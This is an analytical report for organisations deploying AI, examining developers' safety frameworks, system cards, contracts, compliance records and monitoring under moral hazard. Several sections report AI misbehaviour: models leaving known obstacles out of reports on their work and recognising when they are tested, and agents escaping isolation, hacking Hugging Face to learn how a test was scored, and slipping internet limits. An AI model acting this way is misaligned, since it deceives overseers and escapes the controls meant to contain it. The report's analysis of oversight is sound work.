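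Revisions can strengthen a policy too. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the trust the power to request outside reviews of its Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. Counting versions reveals little about whether a policy has become stronger or weaker, so an operator needs to read each change.

### How Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause

Anthropic had promised since 2023 "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards", in the words of its change log. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force from May 2025, let it deploy or even store a model only if the model's abilities were well short of the thresholds, or if Anthropic had put the stronger safeguards in place and checked that they were enough. If it could not meet the second condition immediately, it had to reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime.

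The February 2026 rewrite ended the general pledge. Anthropic (2026) attributed the change partly to its worry that careless competitors would set the pace and partly to ambiguous test results. It had expected the thresholds to show clearly when a model had become dangerous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but those results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

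Anthropic had also hoped that clear evidence of danger would persuade governments to act, but governments had moved slowly. Some of the policy's future requirements might have been impossible for Anthropic to meet alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which considered protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept the pledge on paper by defining the higher safety levels so that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

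Anthropic still promises to delay in only two situations, both involving models that cross the threshold for automated research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

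That leaves out a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic now has no duty to delay in such a race, where the old pledge would have been hardest to keep. It also has no duty to delay when it lacks good evidence about its competitors, which it expects to happen in many cases. It says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, and Anthropic (2026) explained on its updates page that an April revision made its freedom to do so clearer. But an operator cannot rely on that freedom as it could on a promise to pause.

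Mowshowitz's complaint that people had relied on the old promises to make important decisions is hard to answer. A promise to be careful is most useful when keeping it means giving something up, and Anthropic withdrew this one because it expected to have to give up too much. Anthropic concedes in its policy that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". It can reply that changing the rule early and openly was more honest than breaking it later. That is a good defence against the charge of deceit but a weaker one against the complaint about reliance, because the new policy took effect on the day Anthropic announced it. A hospital that had signed a three-year contract in September 2023, when the first version appeared, would still have had seven months left on it when the policy changed.

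The hospital's patients probably lost little direct protection, because the pledge concerned catastrophes and a pause in training would not have corrected dosing errors. But the hospital learned that a developer may withdraw even its best-known safety promise for reasons unrelated to its customers.

### Did OpenAI rewrite its rules after the summer of 2026?

As of late November, OpenAI does not appear to have published the new Preparedness Framework it announced in August 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published November 17, still assesses models under the existing framework, with its High and Critical levels. Operators have been relying for at least three months on a framework that OpenAI had said it would replace.

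OpenAI has since changed its practices and published an account of them on November 18, which EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) summarised. Models and their safeguards must pass a safety review before they move from research to use by employees, and again before public release. OpenAI trains its research models without live internet access, and a system called Control Room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power OpenAI needs, according to Constantin.

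These measures are meant to stop a model from escaping OpenAI's own systems. They protect a bank from harm an escaped model might do, but they have little bearing on whether the model gives the bank's staff correct answers. The account also describes OpenAI's current practice, without a commitment to continue it.

Sometimes a developer is more careful than its framework requires. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI held back an earlier model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it was not good enough at staying within the limits of its task and telling users what it had done. Neither fault falls under the three capabilities OpenAI tracks. Operators benefited from the decision, but they could not have predicted it from the framework, and they have no assurance that OpenAI would decide the same way again.

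### Reading a system card as an operator

The GPT-6.2 card mixes measurements with conclusions, and an operator should give them different weight. One internal test used flaws in Google's Chrome browser and its V8 engine that became public between June and August 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice on the target in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae. Another team could in principle repeat this measurement, but a bank can't learn from the figure alone how often an attacker would get past the released model's safeguards.

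OpenAI judged that GPT-6.2 Sol is at the Critical level for cybersecurity, although the evidence was inconclusive because no model managed to attack a fully protected target and the 15 hardest challenges remained unsolved. OpenAI evidently thought the other results were serious enough. Its judgement that the model falls short of the High level for self-improvement deserves closer scrutiny, because it spares the company extra work, whereas a Critical rating adds to it.

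An outside firm, Irregular, supplied some of the cybersecurity evidence. In its evaluation, GPT-6.2 Astra found and exploited previously unknown flaws in widely used systems, including one that let a malicious app read private data on a popular mobile operating system without permission. An operator can give this result more weight than OpenAI's own tests because it comes from another organisation and adds to the case for caution. But the evaluation covers what the model can do to other people's software, so it does not support the card's claims about health, honesty or reliability on long tasks, and an operator should not trust the whole card more because of it.

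Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the OpenAI finding that matters most to a hospital: both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. If a hospital asks a model with this fault to check 400 prescriptions and the model cannot open 12 of the files, it might still report that it has finished the job. No threshold in the framework covers this fault, so the hospital has to compare the number of prescriptions checked with the number submitted.

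OpenAI also found more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra recognises when it is being tested, which could make every other result on the model's behaviour too favourable. Suppose it recognises half the tests. If it hides obstacles in 2% of the tasks it recognises as tests and in 10% of all others, the rate in the card would be 6%, but the hospital would see 10%. OpenAI says the models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Mowshowitz thinks equal scores suggest that OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects such tests to become more misleading over time. This is plausible, but the scores alone cannot confirm it.

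Finally, an operator has to check that the card describes the product it is buying. A week after releasing Astra and Sol, OpenAI introduced the conversational version in ChatGPT, called simply GPT-6.2. GeekWeek reported that this version is better than before at resisting attempts to get round its rules. In early tests of Astra and Sol, however, OpenAI had found a decline in this resistance and adjusted the models' refusals in response. A hospital that confused the products could misjudge how well its own resists such attempts.

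Cards can also change after publication. OpenAI added results from updated alignment tests to its GPT-6 Astra card on September 22 and a section on a new kind of always-on agent a week later, according to the card's change log (OpenAI, 2026). The operator's safety committee should save a dated copy of the card it relied on and note which product and version the card describes.

### What does the contract promise?

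A system card may report hundreds of results, but the commercial terms determine which of them the developer is accountable for. OpenAI's standard terms for business customers have followed the usual pattern for software. The company promises that the service will broadly match its documentation, and otherwise supplies it "as is", without promising accurate output. The customer must judge whether an answer suits its purpose, with human review where necessary. OpenAI's liability is normally limited to about what the customer paid over the previous year. Large customers can sometimes negotiate better terms.

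Suppose a hospital pays $300,000 a year for a model and faces $6 million in claims after a series of wrong doses. Under such a limit it could recover at most 5% of its loss, and only if it could show that OpenAI had broken the contract, which the disclaimer of accuracy would make difficult. A good score on health questions in the system card would not help unless the contract treated the card as part of the documentation. Even then, an average score can't establish how the model will perform for any one patient.

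A developer can express confidence in a model in its card and disclaim responsibility for it in the terms without contradicting itself. The card reports how the model did in the developer's tests, and the terms leave the customer with the risk that it will do worse elsewhere. An operator that wants to rely on a particular finding can ask the developer to warrant it, for example by promising to give notice if a new version scores worse on health questions. If the developer refuses, the operator should plan to bear any loss it suffers if the finding doesn't hold.

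## Have developers kept to what they published?

Evidence on whether developers follow their own frameworks is scarce. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, outside assessments of compliance remain limited, partly because most frameworks are recent, little information is public and no standardised external audit exists. Researchers have mostly scored older, simpler promises or graded companies' safety practices as a whole. The rest of the evidence comes from disputes over particular models, developers' admissions, and incidents in the summer of 2026 in which AI agents at two companies broke into other organisations' systems during tests.

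### Promises to the White House

In 2023 fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to test their models for serious dangers, protect the models' weights (the files that make up a trained model), and report publicly on what their models can and cannot do. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked how many of these promises the companies had visibly kept.

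The commitments were too vague to score directly, so the researchers split them into 30 yes-or-no questions based on the original wording. One question was whether a company limits access to its model weights to the staff who need it. A company earned a point for each question if its own published documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that the answer was yes. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-question pairs. They agreed on about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

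The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 points out of 30 (83%), followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple scored lowest, with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced models, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%.

The companies did worst on their commitment to protect model weights. The paper gives the average score as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only the lower figure fits its other results. Eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero and none earned more than two of the three available points, so together they earned at most 10 of 48 points, or about 21%.

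These scores measure what companies documented, which may differ from what they did. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish evidence, and they have good reason to keep some security measures secret. If a company never documents a promise it has broken, its expected score is

score = share of promises kept × share of kept promises that it documents.

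A group of companies that kept 85% of its security promises but documented only 20% of those would score 17%, the same as a group that kept 20% and documented 85% of those. A bank judging whether thieves could steal a model would want to know which group it was dealing with, and it couldn't learn that from the score.

The scoring was also generous in places. Most companies got full credit for marking AI-generated sound and images, but many of them made no models that produce either. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a constructive step even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. For example, Meta's partnerships with child-safety groups earned it the point for protecting children, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The true share of promises kept could therefore be higher or lower than 53%.

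Commitments to report publicly are the exception, because a developer breaks them by not publishing the information. The researchers judged that OpenAI, the highest-scoring company in the study, had not adequately reported its leading model's limitations or the uses it was suited to, both of which a hospital needs to know.

### Grades from the Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is broader and more recent. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published this fourth edition in July 2026. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public material and a survey that five of the companies answered. Each expert chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged the grades.

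Anthropic came first with a C+. Google DeepMind's grade stayed at C, while OpenAI's fell to C from the C+ it had received in the previous edition, which Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, had announced for the institute in December. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Four companies appear in both this index and the White House study:

| Company | Share of White House points (Wang and colleagues) | Overall grade (Future of Life Institute) | Grade for safety framework (Future of Life Institute) |
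|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | C | C+ |
| Anthropic | 80% | C+ | B- |
| Google | 77% | C | C |
| Meta | 67% | D+ | C- |

The grades look harsher because the experts compared each company with an absolute standard of good practice, while Wang and colleagues asked only for some evidence that a company had acted. Neither column measures whether a company followed its framework. The framework grade depends mainly on how well the company says it will identify, analyse and treat risks, so a developer could earn a good grade for a strict framework that it ignored.

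The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify individual claims and must assume companies' official reports are true. It also finds it hard to distinguish a company that does little from one that discloses little. xAI, for example, fell from fourth place to seventh in the first edition for which it did not answer the survey. Some indicators also reward agreement with the institute's aims by giving companies credit for answering its survey and for endorsing a 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. An operator that disagrees with that call would want to discount the credit for endorsing it.

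The index's most relevant finding for an operator is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models approached certain danger levels. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it. A developer that openly withdraws a promise has not broken it, so an operator that counted only breaches would find none by a developer that dropped every rule just before it became difficult to follow.

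### Rules that change without notice

Checking compliance requires knowing which rule was in force at the time. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions of developers' frameworks and examined whether readers would have learned what changed from the developer's own account of each revision. Where the developer published an account, it did not fully identify 64% of the material changes. It gave no indication of 30%, and for another 34% it named the commitment or its general type but not the direction or substance of the change.

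Three-quarters of the changes that Zhu traced weakened or removed a commitment. Developers left out 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings, as would be expected if companies prefer to advertise good news. Zhu's method may exaggerate the proportion of weakenings, because he counted a commitment as weakened if it became stricter in one respect and looser in another. He also used a language model for the first round of coding and individually reviewed only about a third of the results, and no second person coded them independently.

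Zhu's study measures whether developers announce new rules. It does not test whether they followed the old ones, but it found obstacles to checking. Nine times, a developer replaced a file with altered text without giving it a new version number. Anthropic has withdrawn three earlier versions of its Frontier Compliance Framework, the document it wrote for laws such as California's SB 53, though it still publishes a list of what changed. An outsider who did not save the December 2025 version cannot check Anthropic's conduct against it.

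Anthropic does much better with its Responsible Scaling Policy. It has published a marked-up copy with every revision since version 2.2. Zhu examined the copy for version 3.1 in full and found that it showed all five material changes from version 3.0. A reader relying on Anthropic's change log alone would have missed at least part of two of them.

### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public on March 25, 2025, without a model card, which is Google's name for a system card. It had promised the White House in 2023 to publish reports on significant new models, and had promised in Seoul in 2024 to be open about how it was carrying out its safety commitments. Critics said it had broken both promises.

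Google replied that the release was experimental. In TechCrunch's *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports* (2025), Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, said the company had already tested the model for safety and would publish the card when the model became generally available. Google published a short card in mid-April, about three weeks after the launch. TechCrunch's *Google's latest AI model report lacks key safety details, experts say* (2025) noted that the card did not mention Google's Frontier Safety Framework. Google published results under that framework in June, in the technical report that accompanied the general release.

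The dispute continued after the documents appeared. Time's *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge* (2025) reports that sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter in August 2025 accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitment, and that the company replied that it was meeting its public commitments. No regulator settled the dispute, because the promises were voluntary and nobody was responsible for interpreting them.

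The public could use Gemini 2.5 Pro from March, and its mistakes would have been just as harmful whatever Google called the release. Google's defence, which depends on a model being "released" only when the company calls it generally available, may fit the wording of the promise, but the critics have the better argument about its purpose. A company that built the model into its products in the first three weeks had no model card to read. SB 53 has since narrowed this gap by requiring a report no later than the day of release.

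### Did OpenAI break its framework with GPT-5.3-Codex?

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on February 5, 2026. It was the first model the company treated as High for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the model passed the thresholds on all three of the company's cybersecurity tests. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High level but could not rule it out, so it applied the associated safeguards as a precaution.

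OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misalignment for models with High cybersecurity capability, meaning protection against a model that deceives people, hides its abilities or sabotages safety research. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI appeared not to have put these safeguards in place before the release (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). If so, OpenAI had broken its framework, which SB 53 had required it to follow since January.

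OpenAI replied that the group had misread the rule. It said these extra safeguards are needed only if a model has both High cybersecurity capability and long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI said its tests and experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified it in the system card.

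The critics disputed both parts of this reply. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release. It also argued that OpenAI could not show the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led the field in completing tasks on its own. OpenAI said it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* had also listed long-range autonomy among its "Research Categories", meaning the company was still developing ways to test for it.

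OpenAI used different standards of proof for cybersecurity and autonomy. It applied cybersecurity safeguards because it could not rule out a dangerous ability, but left autonomy safeguards off because the model had not demonstrated one. Given how uncertain its autonomy tests were, the more cautious standard would probably have required the disputed safeguards too. This inconsistency weakens OpenAI's defence considerably, though it does not prove a breach, because the framework may allow different standards.

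California's Attorney General declined to tell Nolan whether his office was investigating the charge. By late November 2026 no regulator or court appears to have ruled on it, and the state's lawsuit that month concerned the attack on Hugging Face. Without a ruling, an operator can't treat the case as a proven violation or assume that OpenAI was cleared. The case does show that a developer may interpret an unclear rule in its own favour when the rule would delay a product.

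### Shortfalls that developers reported themselves

Some lapses are known only because the developer admitted them. In *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic reported that it had finished one set of tests three days late during its first year under the policy. It had also left standard techniques out of some tests, so those tests may have slightly underestimated what its models could do. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk.

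A three-day delay hardly matters to a hospital, but the missing techniques could matter more, because a test that underestimates a model's abilities can fail to show that it has crossed a threshold. Outsiders could not have found either problem in the published results, so the admission is some evidence that Anthropic checked its own work. However, Anthropic also chose what to disclose and judged how serious it was.

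The most serious admissions came in 2026. On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that two of its named models and an internal one had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). One model published malicious software that ran on 15 systems. Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) reported that Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

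These incidents did not clearly violate Anthropic's framework. It has no threshold for hacking, and its threshold for sabotage is probably too high to cover a botched test that harms three companies. If an operator had asked only whether Anthropic had complied with its framework, Anthropic might have truthfully said yes, even after its models had broken into other people's systems.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

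OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from July 11 to 13, 2026, during a cybersecurity test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. On July 20, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration…* (2026) on August 26. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored, and less at stealing the answers.

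Fifteen states demanded an explanation from OpenAI, alleging in a letter that it had failed to confirm that its supposedly isolated test environment was isolated (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI had told Fortune in July that it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would publish what it learned, and it did so in August.

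The attack clearly shows that a control failed. It is harder to establish whether OpenAI also broke its framework, because two different rules are at issue.

OpenAI's framework says the company will halt further development of a model at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. Several experts said in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* (Nolan, 2026) that the models behind the attack appeared to meet the definition of Critical. OpenAI did not answer the question of whether they did. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought a plain reading put the models at Critical, but acknowledged that the wording left room for dispute. The definition refers to unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and the flaws used in the attack may not have included the most severe kind.

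OpenAI said on August 7 that it could not rule out the Critical level for its upcoming model Astra (Reuters, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, 2026), and it stopped internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company also paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until August 28. It formally placed Astra at Critical on September 1. These steps resemble what the framework requires, but OpenAI itself decided when the level applied and when its safeguards were good enough to continue.

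The other rule is the one from the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. In February OpenAI defended itself by saying its model lacked long-range autonomy. It could hardly use the same defence for the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which reportedly worked on their own for days. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, as High for cybersecurity, and Johnston asked where the safeguards against misalignment were. If OpenAI had left them out, it had probably broken its own rule. If it had put them in place, they were inadequate, because they did not prevent the attack. An operator needs to know which happened, because a new rule would help if the safeguards were inadequate but not if OpenAI was ignoring the rule it already had.

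The attack strengthens the Midas Project's broader point that OpenAI should not have let a safeguard depend on an ability it could not measure well. It does not settle the February dispute in the group's favour, because GPT-5.3-Codex was an earlier model and may have been less autonomous.

### What do the pauses show?

Both companies stopped some of their work that summer. Anthropic halted external cybersecurity tests and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September OpenAI announced a broader pause in training, testing and running its most capable models with tools. It said it would resume training only when confident that it had additional safeguards.

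News agencies disagreed about the cause of OpenAI's second pause. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traced it to September 20, when an agent got round limits on its internet access during training. An agent had also gone beyond its limits in the attack on Hugging Face, about two and a half months earlier. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), connected the pause to other incidents earlier in the summer in which agents had exceeded their limits. By mid-November OpenAI was releasing new models again.

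A pause usually means that something has gone wrong, so it counts against the developer's controls. It can also be evidence that the developer keeps its word, especially if a published rule required the pause. OpenAI's August pauses fit its rule for Critical models, so they are some evidence that it follows the rule, at least once it accepts that the rule applies. Neither of the two situations in which Anthropic must delay seems to have caused its pause, so the pause was probably voluntary, as was OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra.

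A developer that never pauses is hard to compare with one that does, because it may have had no incidents, missed them, or carried on despite them. An operator that counted every pause against a developer would favour one that missed or ignored incidents over one that found a fault and stopped.

### How much does the record prove?

Scorecards that rely on company documents favour developers that publish a lot, while counts of published incidents penalise them. Suppose one developer has five serious lapses in a year, finds four and publishes them all. A second has fifteen, finds three and publishes those. The second looks better by one incident, although it had three times as many lapses. To correct for this, an operator would need to know how hard each developer searches for lapses, which companies rarely disclose.

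An operator also cannot calculate a breach rate from the disputed cases without knowing how many rules applied to how many models, and how often outsiders would have noticed a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro drew criticism because anyone could see that its model card was missing. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex began because OpenAI published a rating that seemed to trigger a rule. A developer that skipped an internal check and published nothing about it would not appear among the disputed cases.

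The record supports more confidence in some promises than in others. Developers usually publish the reports they have promised, though sometimes late or with little detail, and anyone can check whether they have done so. When a promise applies only under certain conditions, an operator should expect the developer to decide whether those conditions are met, and the GPT-5.3-Codex case suggests that it may decide in favour of release. Promises about internal controls have the weakest support. OpenAI's controls failed to contain its agents, and the company took a week to trace the attack to those agents. Anthropic disclosed its incidents at least three months after the earliest of them occurred.

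None of this shows that OpenAI and Anthropic are less reliable than their competitors. They rank near the top of both scorecards, and outsiders know much about their failures because the companies published reports or let METR investigate. A bank that responded to these failures by switching to a developer that discloses less might get better controls, or it might only hear less about bad ones.

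## What changes when the relying party cannot observe compliance?

Promises about a developer's internal controls have the weakest support because outsiders rarely see those controls at work. A developer has the same difficulty when an army promises to use a model only in certain ways. In both cases, the party making the promise knows that the other cannot observe whether it is kept.

### Moral hazard

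Economists call this problem moral hazard. It arises when one party's hidden actions affect the likelihood of a loss that another party partly bears. For example, a driver whose insurer pays for every dent has less reason to park carefully. Bengt Holmstrom's *Moral hazard and observability* (1979) traces the problem to a lack of information, since people cannot base a contract on an action they cannot observe.

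One of Holmstrom's examples is a repairman whose effort determines how long a machine will run, on average, before it breaks down. The owner sees the breakdown but not the effort. A flat wage gives the repairman no reason to try, so the owner pays him more when the machine lasts longer, which makes his income depend partly on luck. With the numbers Holmstrom chose, the owner gets half the effort under the best contract of this kind that he could have required by watching, and Holmstrom's measure of their joint welfare falls by a quarter.

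A hospital, like the owner, sees how the model performs but not how carefully the developer tested it. Paying the developer by results could discourage frequent faults such as crashes. It would do less to prevent rare disasters, because a careless developer may go years without one, and the liability limits in standard contracts leave the hospital with most of the loss anyway.

Holmstrom also worked out when extra information helps. Let *x* be the outcome, *y* the extra signal and *a* the hidden action. The signal is worthless if the probability of *x* and *y* together splits into two factors, only one of which depends on the action:

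P(*x*, *y* | *a*) = *u*(*x*, *y*) · *v*(*x*, *a*).

This means that for any given outcome, the signal is equally likely whatever the repairman did. Any other signal, however noisy, can make both parties better off if it costs nothing to collect and use. For instance, a report on which part failed is valuable because the owner can pay the repairman more when the fault was outside his control. A hospital therefore shouldn't dismiss a test log just because it is incomplete.

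The theorem assumes that both parties observe the signal, since otherwise they could not use it in their contract. An army may have good evidence of how it uses a model but be unable to show that evidence to the developer.

### How likely must detection be?

*Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys a branch of game theory that began with arms control in the 1960s and spread to auditing and environmental monitoring. In an inspection game, an inspector with limited resources checks whether another party, the inspectee, follows rules it might gain from breaking. The inspectee can be the developer, when a hospital worries about skipped tests, or the army, when a developer worries about misuse.

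Suppose a breach gains the inspectee *g* if nobody detects it and costs it *p* if somebody does, both compared with keeping the rule. If the chance of detection is *q*, the breach is worth on average

(1 − *q*)*g* − *qp*.

This is zero or less once

*q* ≥ *g*/(*g* + *p*).

In *Applications of Inspection Games*, Avenhaus (2004) derives an equivalent condition for a state that has signed a disarmament treaty. If the state gains 1 from an undetected breach (*g*) and loses 4 from a detected one (*p*), it no longer benefits from a breach once the chance of detection reaches 20%. The relying party can therefore deter a breach while leaving most of the other party's conduct unwatched. Holmstrom noted that even extremely rare checks are enough if they are exact and penalties can be very high.

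The cost *p* is the inspectee's loss from being caught, minus any gain it keeps. Suppose a developer earns $50 million by skipping a test and releasing a model early. A fine of $1 million, the maximum for one violation under California's SB 53, would leave it $49 million better off even if detection were certain. If detection also cost it $249 million in lost business, it would end up $200 million worse off, and the threshold would be 50/(50 + 200), which is again 20%. Nearly all the deterrence in this example comes from the lost business.

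The chance of detection is the chance that a check takes place multiplied by the chance that it finds the breach. A review that catches 60% of breaches gives a 20% chance of detection if it takes place a third of the time. A review that catches only 10% could not reach 20% even if it took place every time. False alarms raise the threshold a little, because they penalise good behaviour too. If an honest developer has a 5% chance of being falsely accused and loses 2 when that happens, the threshold in the example rises from 20% to 22%.

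An inspector must also keep inspecting after the other party starts to comply. Avenhaus gives the example of ticket checks on Munich's public transport. If every passenger paid, there would be no fines to collect, and the transit operator would be tempted to withdraw its inspectors. Passengers would then stop paying. When neither side can commit in advance, some passengers always travel without a ticket. A hospital can avoid this problem by writing random audits into its contract and setting aside the money for them.

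The timing of audits also matters. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) models an inspectee who can count the inspector's visits. Suppose a contract allows a hospital one audit a year, which detects only breaches in the month it takes place, and if a breach is detected, the developer loses four times what it would have gained. In von Stengel's solution, the hospital has a 1 in 16 chance of auditing in January, and the chance rises each month until the audit takes place. If the hospital commits to this schedule, the developer follows the rule until the audit. But there is an 11 in 16 chance that the audit takes place before December, and the developer can then safely break the rule for the rest of the year. An independent 20% chance of an audit every month would leave no safe month, but would require an average of 2.4 audits a year.

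If *q* is zero, the breach is worth *g* whatever the penalty, so no penalty can deter it. The relying party then depends on the other party's motives, reputation and internal checks. Customers can only punish breaches they hear about, so reputation helps only when a breach might be exposed, for example by an employee or an accident, and in those cases *q* isn't really zero. Internal reviewers, such as a developer's safety team or an army's lawyers, can see what outsiders cannot, but they work for the organisation they are checking.

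A developer's motives can be enough to make it follow its safety framework even when no one can check. If its managers would hate to skip a safety test, the developer gains nothing by skipping it and needs no deterrent. But an outsider has to infer those motives from the conduct it can see, and a developer with bad motives also has a strong reason to behave well where people are looking.

### Who can see what?

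What each party can observe depends largely on where the model runs. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, put much evidence about this on the public record. In its August 2026 *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out facts that it treated as undisputed.

Anthropic protects the commercial version of its model Claude through training, a usage policy, and safeguards that can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. The military uses dedicated models called Claude Gov, which Anthropic hands over to the department or one of its main contractors. After that, Anthropic cannot see the military's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Its usage policy for the military banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but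 Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it.

Claude Gov includes software that records risk scores for prompts but cannot block the prompts. Holmstrom showed that noisy signals of this kind are valuable, but Anthropic, the party that most needs the scores, cannot read them.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a different design for the company's classified work, in which the military reaches the models only through the cloud and OpenAI runs the safeguards. These include classifiers, programs that sort activity into permitted and suspect types. OpenAI says this design lets it verify for itself that nobody crosses its "red lines", which rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. It also says that engineers and safety researchers with security clearances will be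 "in the loop".

| | Ordinary hosted deployment (commercial Claude) | Hosted deployment on a classified cloud (OpenAI's account) | Delivered model (Claude Gov) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the model | The developer or its cloud partner | OpenAI, through the cloud and with its own safeguards | The military, its contractors and their cloud providers |
| What the developer sees of the use | Automated safeguards check activity as it happens | Classifiers check activity; OpenAI does not specify what its staff can read | Nothing directly |
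| What the developer can do about misuse | Block some requests | Update its safeguards, or end the contract after a breach | Rely on the contract |
| What the operator sees of changes | Outputs, and whatever the developer announces | Outputs, announcements and whatever OpenAI's engineers explain | Each new model, which it tests before use |
| What an outsider can confirm | Published terms, and outputs if it buys access | That OpenAI published this account and parts of the contract | That the government did not dispute these facts in court |

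Although the evidence for the last column came largely from Anthropic's own witnesses and the judge decided the case on written evidence, the opposing party failed to contradict it, which supports it far more than an ally's agreement would. The Department of War had claimed that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. The Department had the model on its own systems and a strong interest in proving the claim, yet it did not explain how Anthropic could do this and later backed away from the argument.

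That evidence does not show what Anthropic trained into the model before delivery. The department's memo also warned of hidden biases. The court replied that the military and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it, and that nothing in the record explained why those tests would miss such biases. This is a fair answer to the memo, but tests can miss problems, especially if a model behaves differently when it recognises that it is being tested. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other "black box" model, so an army cannot avoid this risk by changing suppliers.

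An outsider can confirm much less about OpenAI's arrangement. They can read only the contract excerpts OpenAI chose to publish, and they can't check whether the classifiers work on classified systems or what "in the loop" allows the staff to see. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" in a leaked memo described in the court's order. He was writing about a rival within hours of Anthropic losing its place at the Pentagon, so the remark proves little by itself. OpenAI says that other laboratories have relied mainly on usage policies in national security work, and the court's findings partly support that criticism in Anthropic's case.

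Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, OpenAI could see how its model is used without knowing whether that use complies with its contract. Suppose an analyst asks the model to match a list of names against travel records. A classifier can identify the type of task, but it may be unable to determine whether the people are Americans or why the analyst wants the matches. The contract forbids "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance, but a prompt does not show the user's intention. The contract also forbids the system to direct autonomous weapons independently where law or policy requires human control, but the software does not show whether an officer really considered a strike before approving it.

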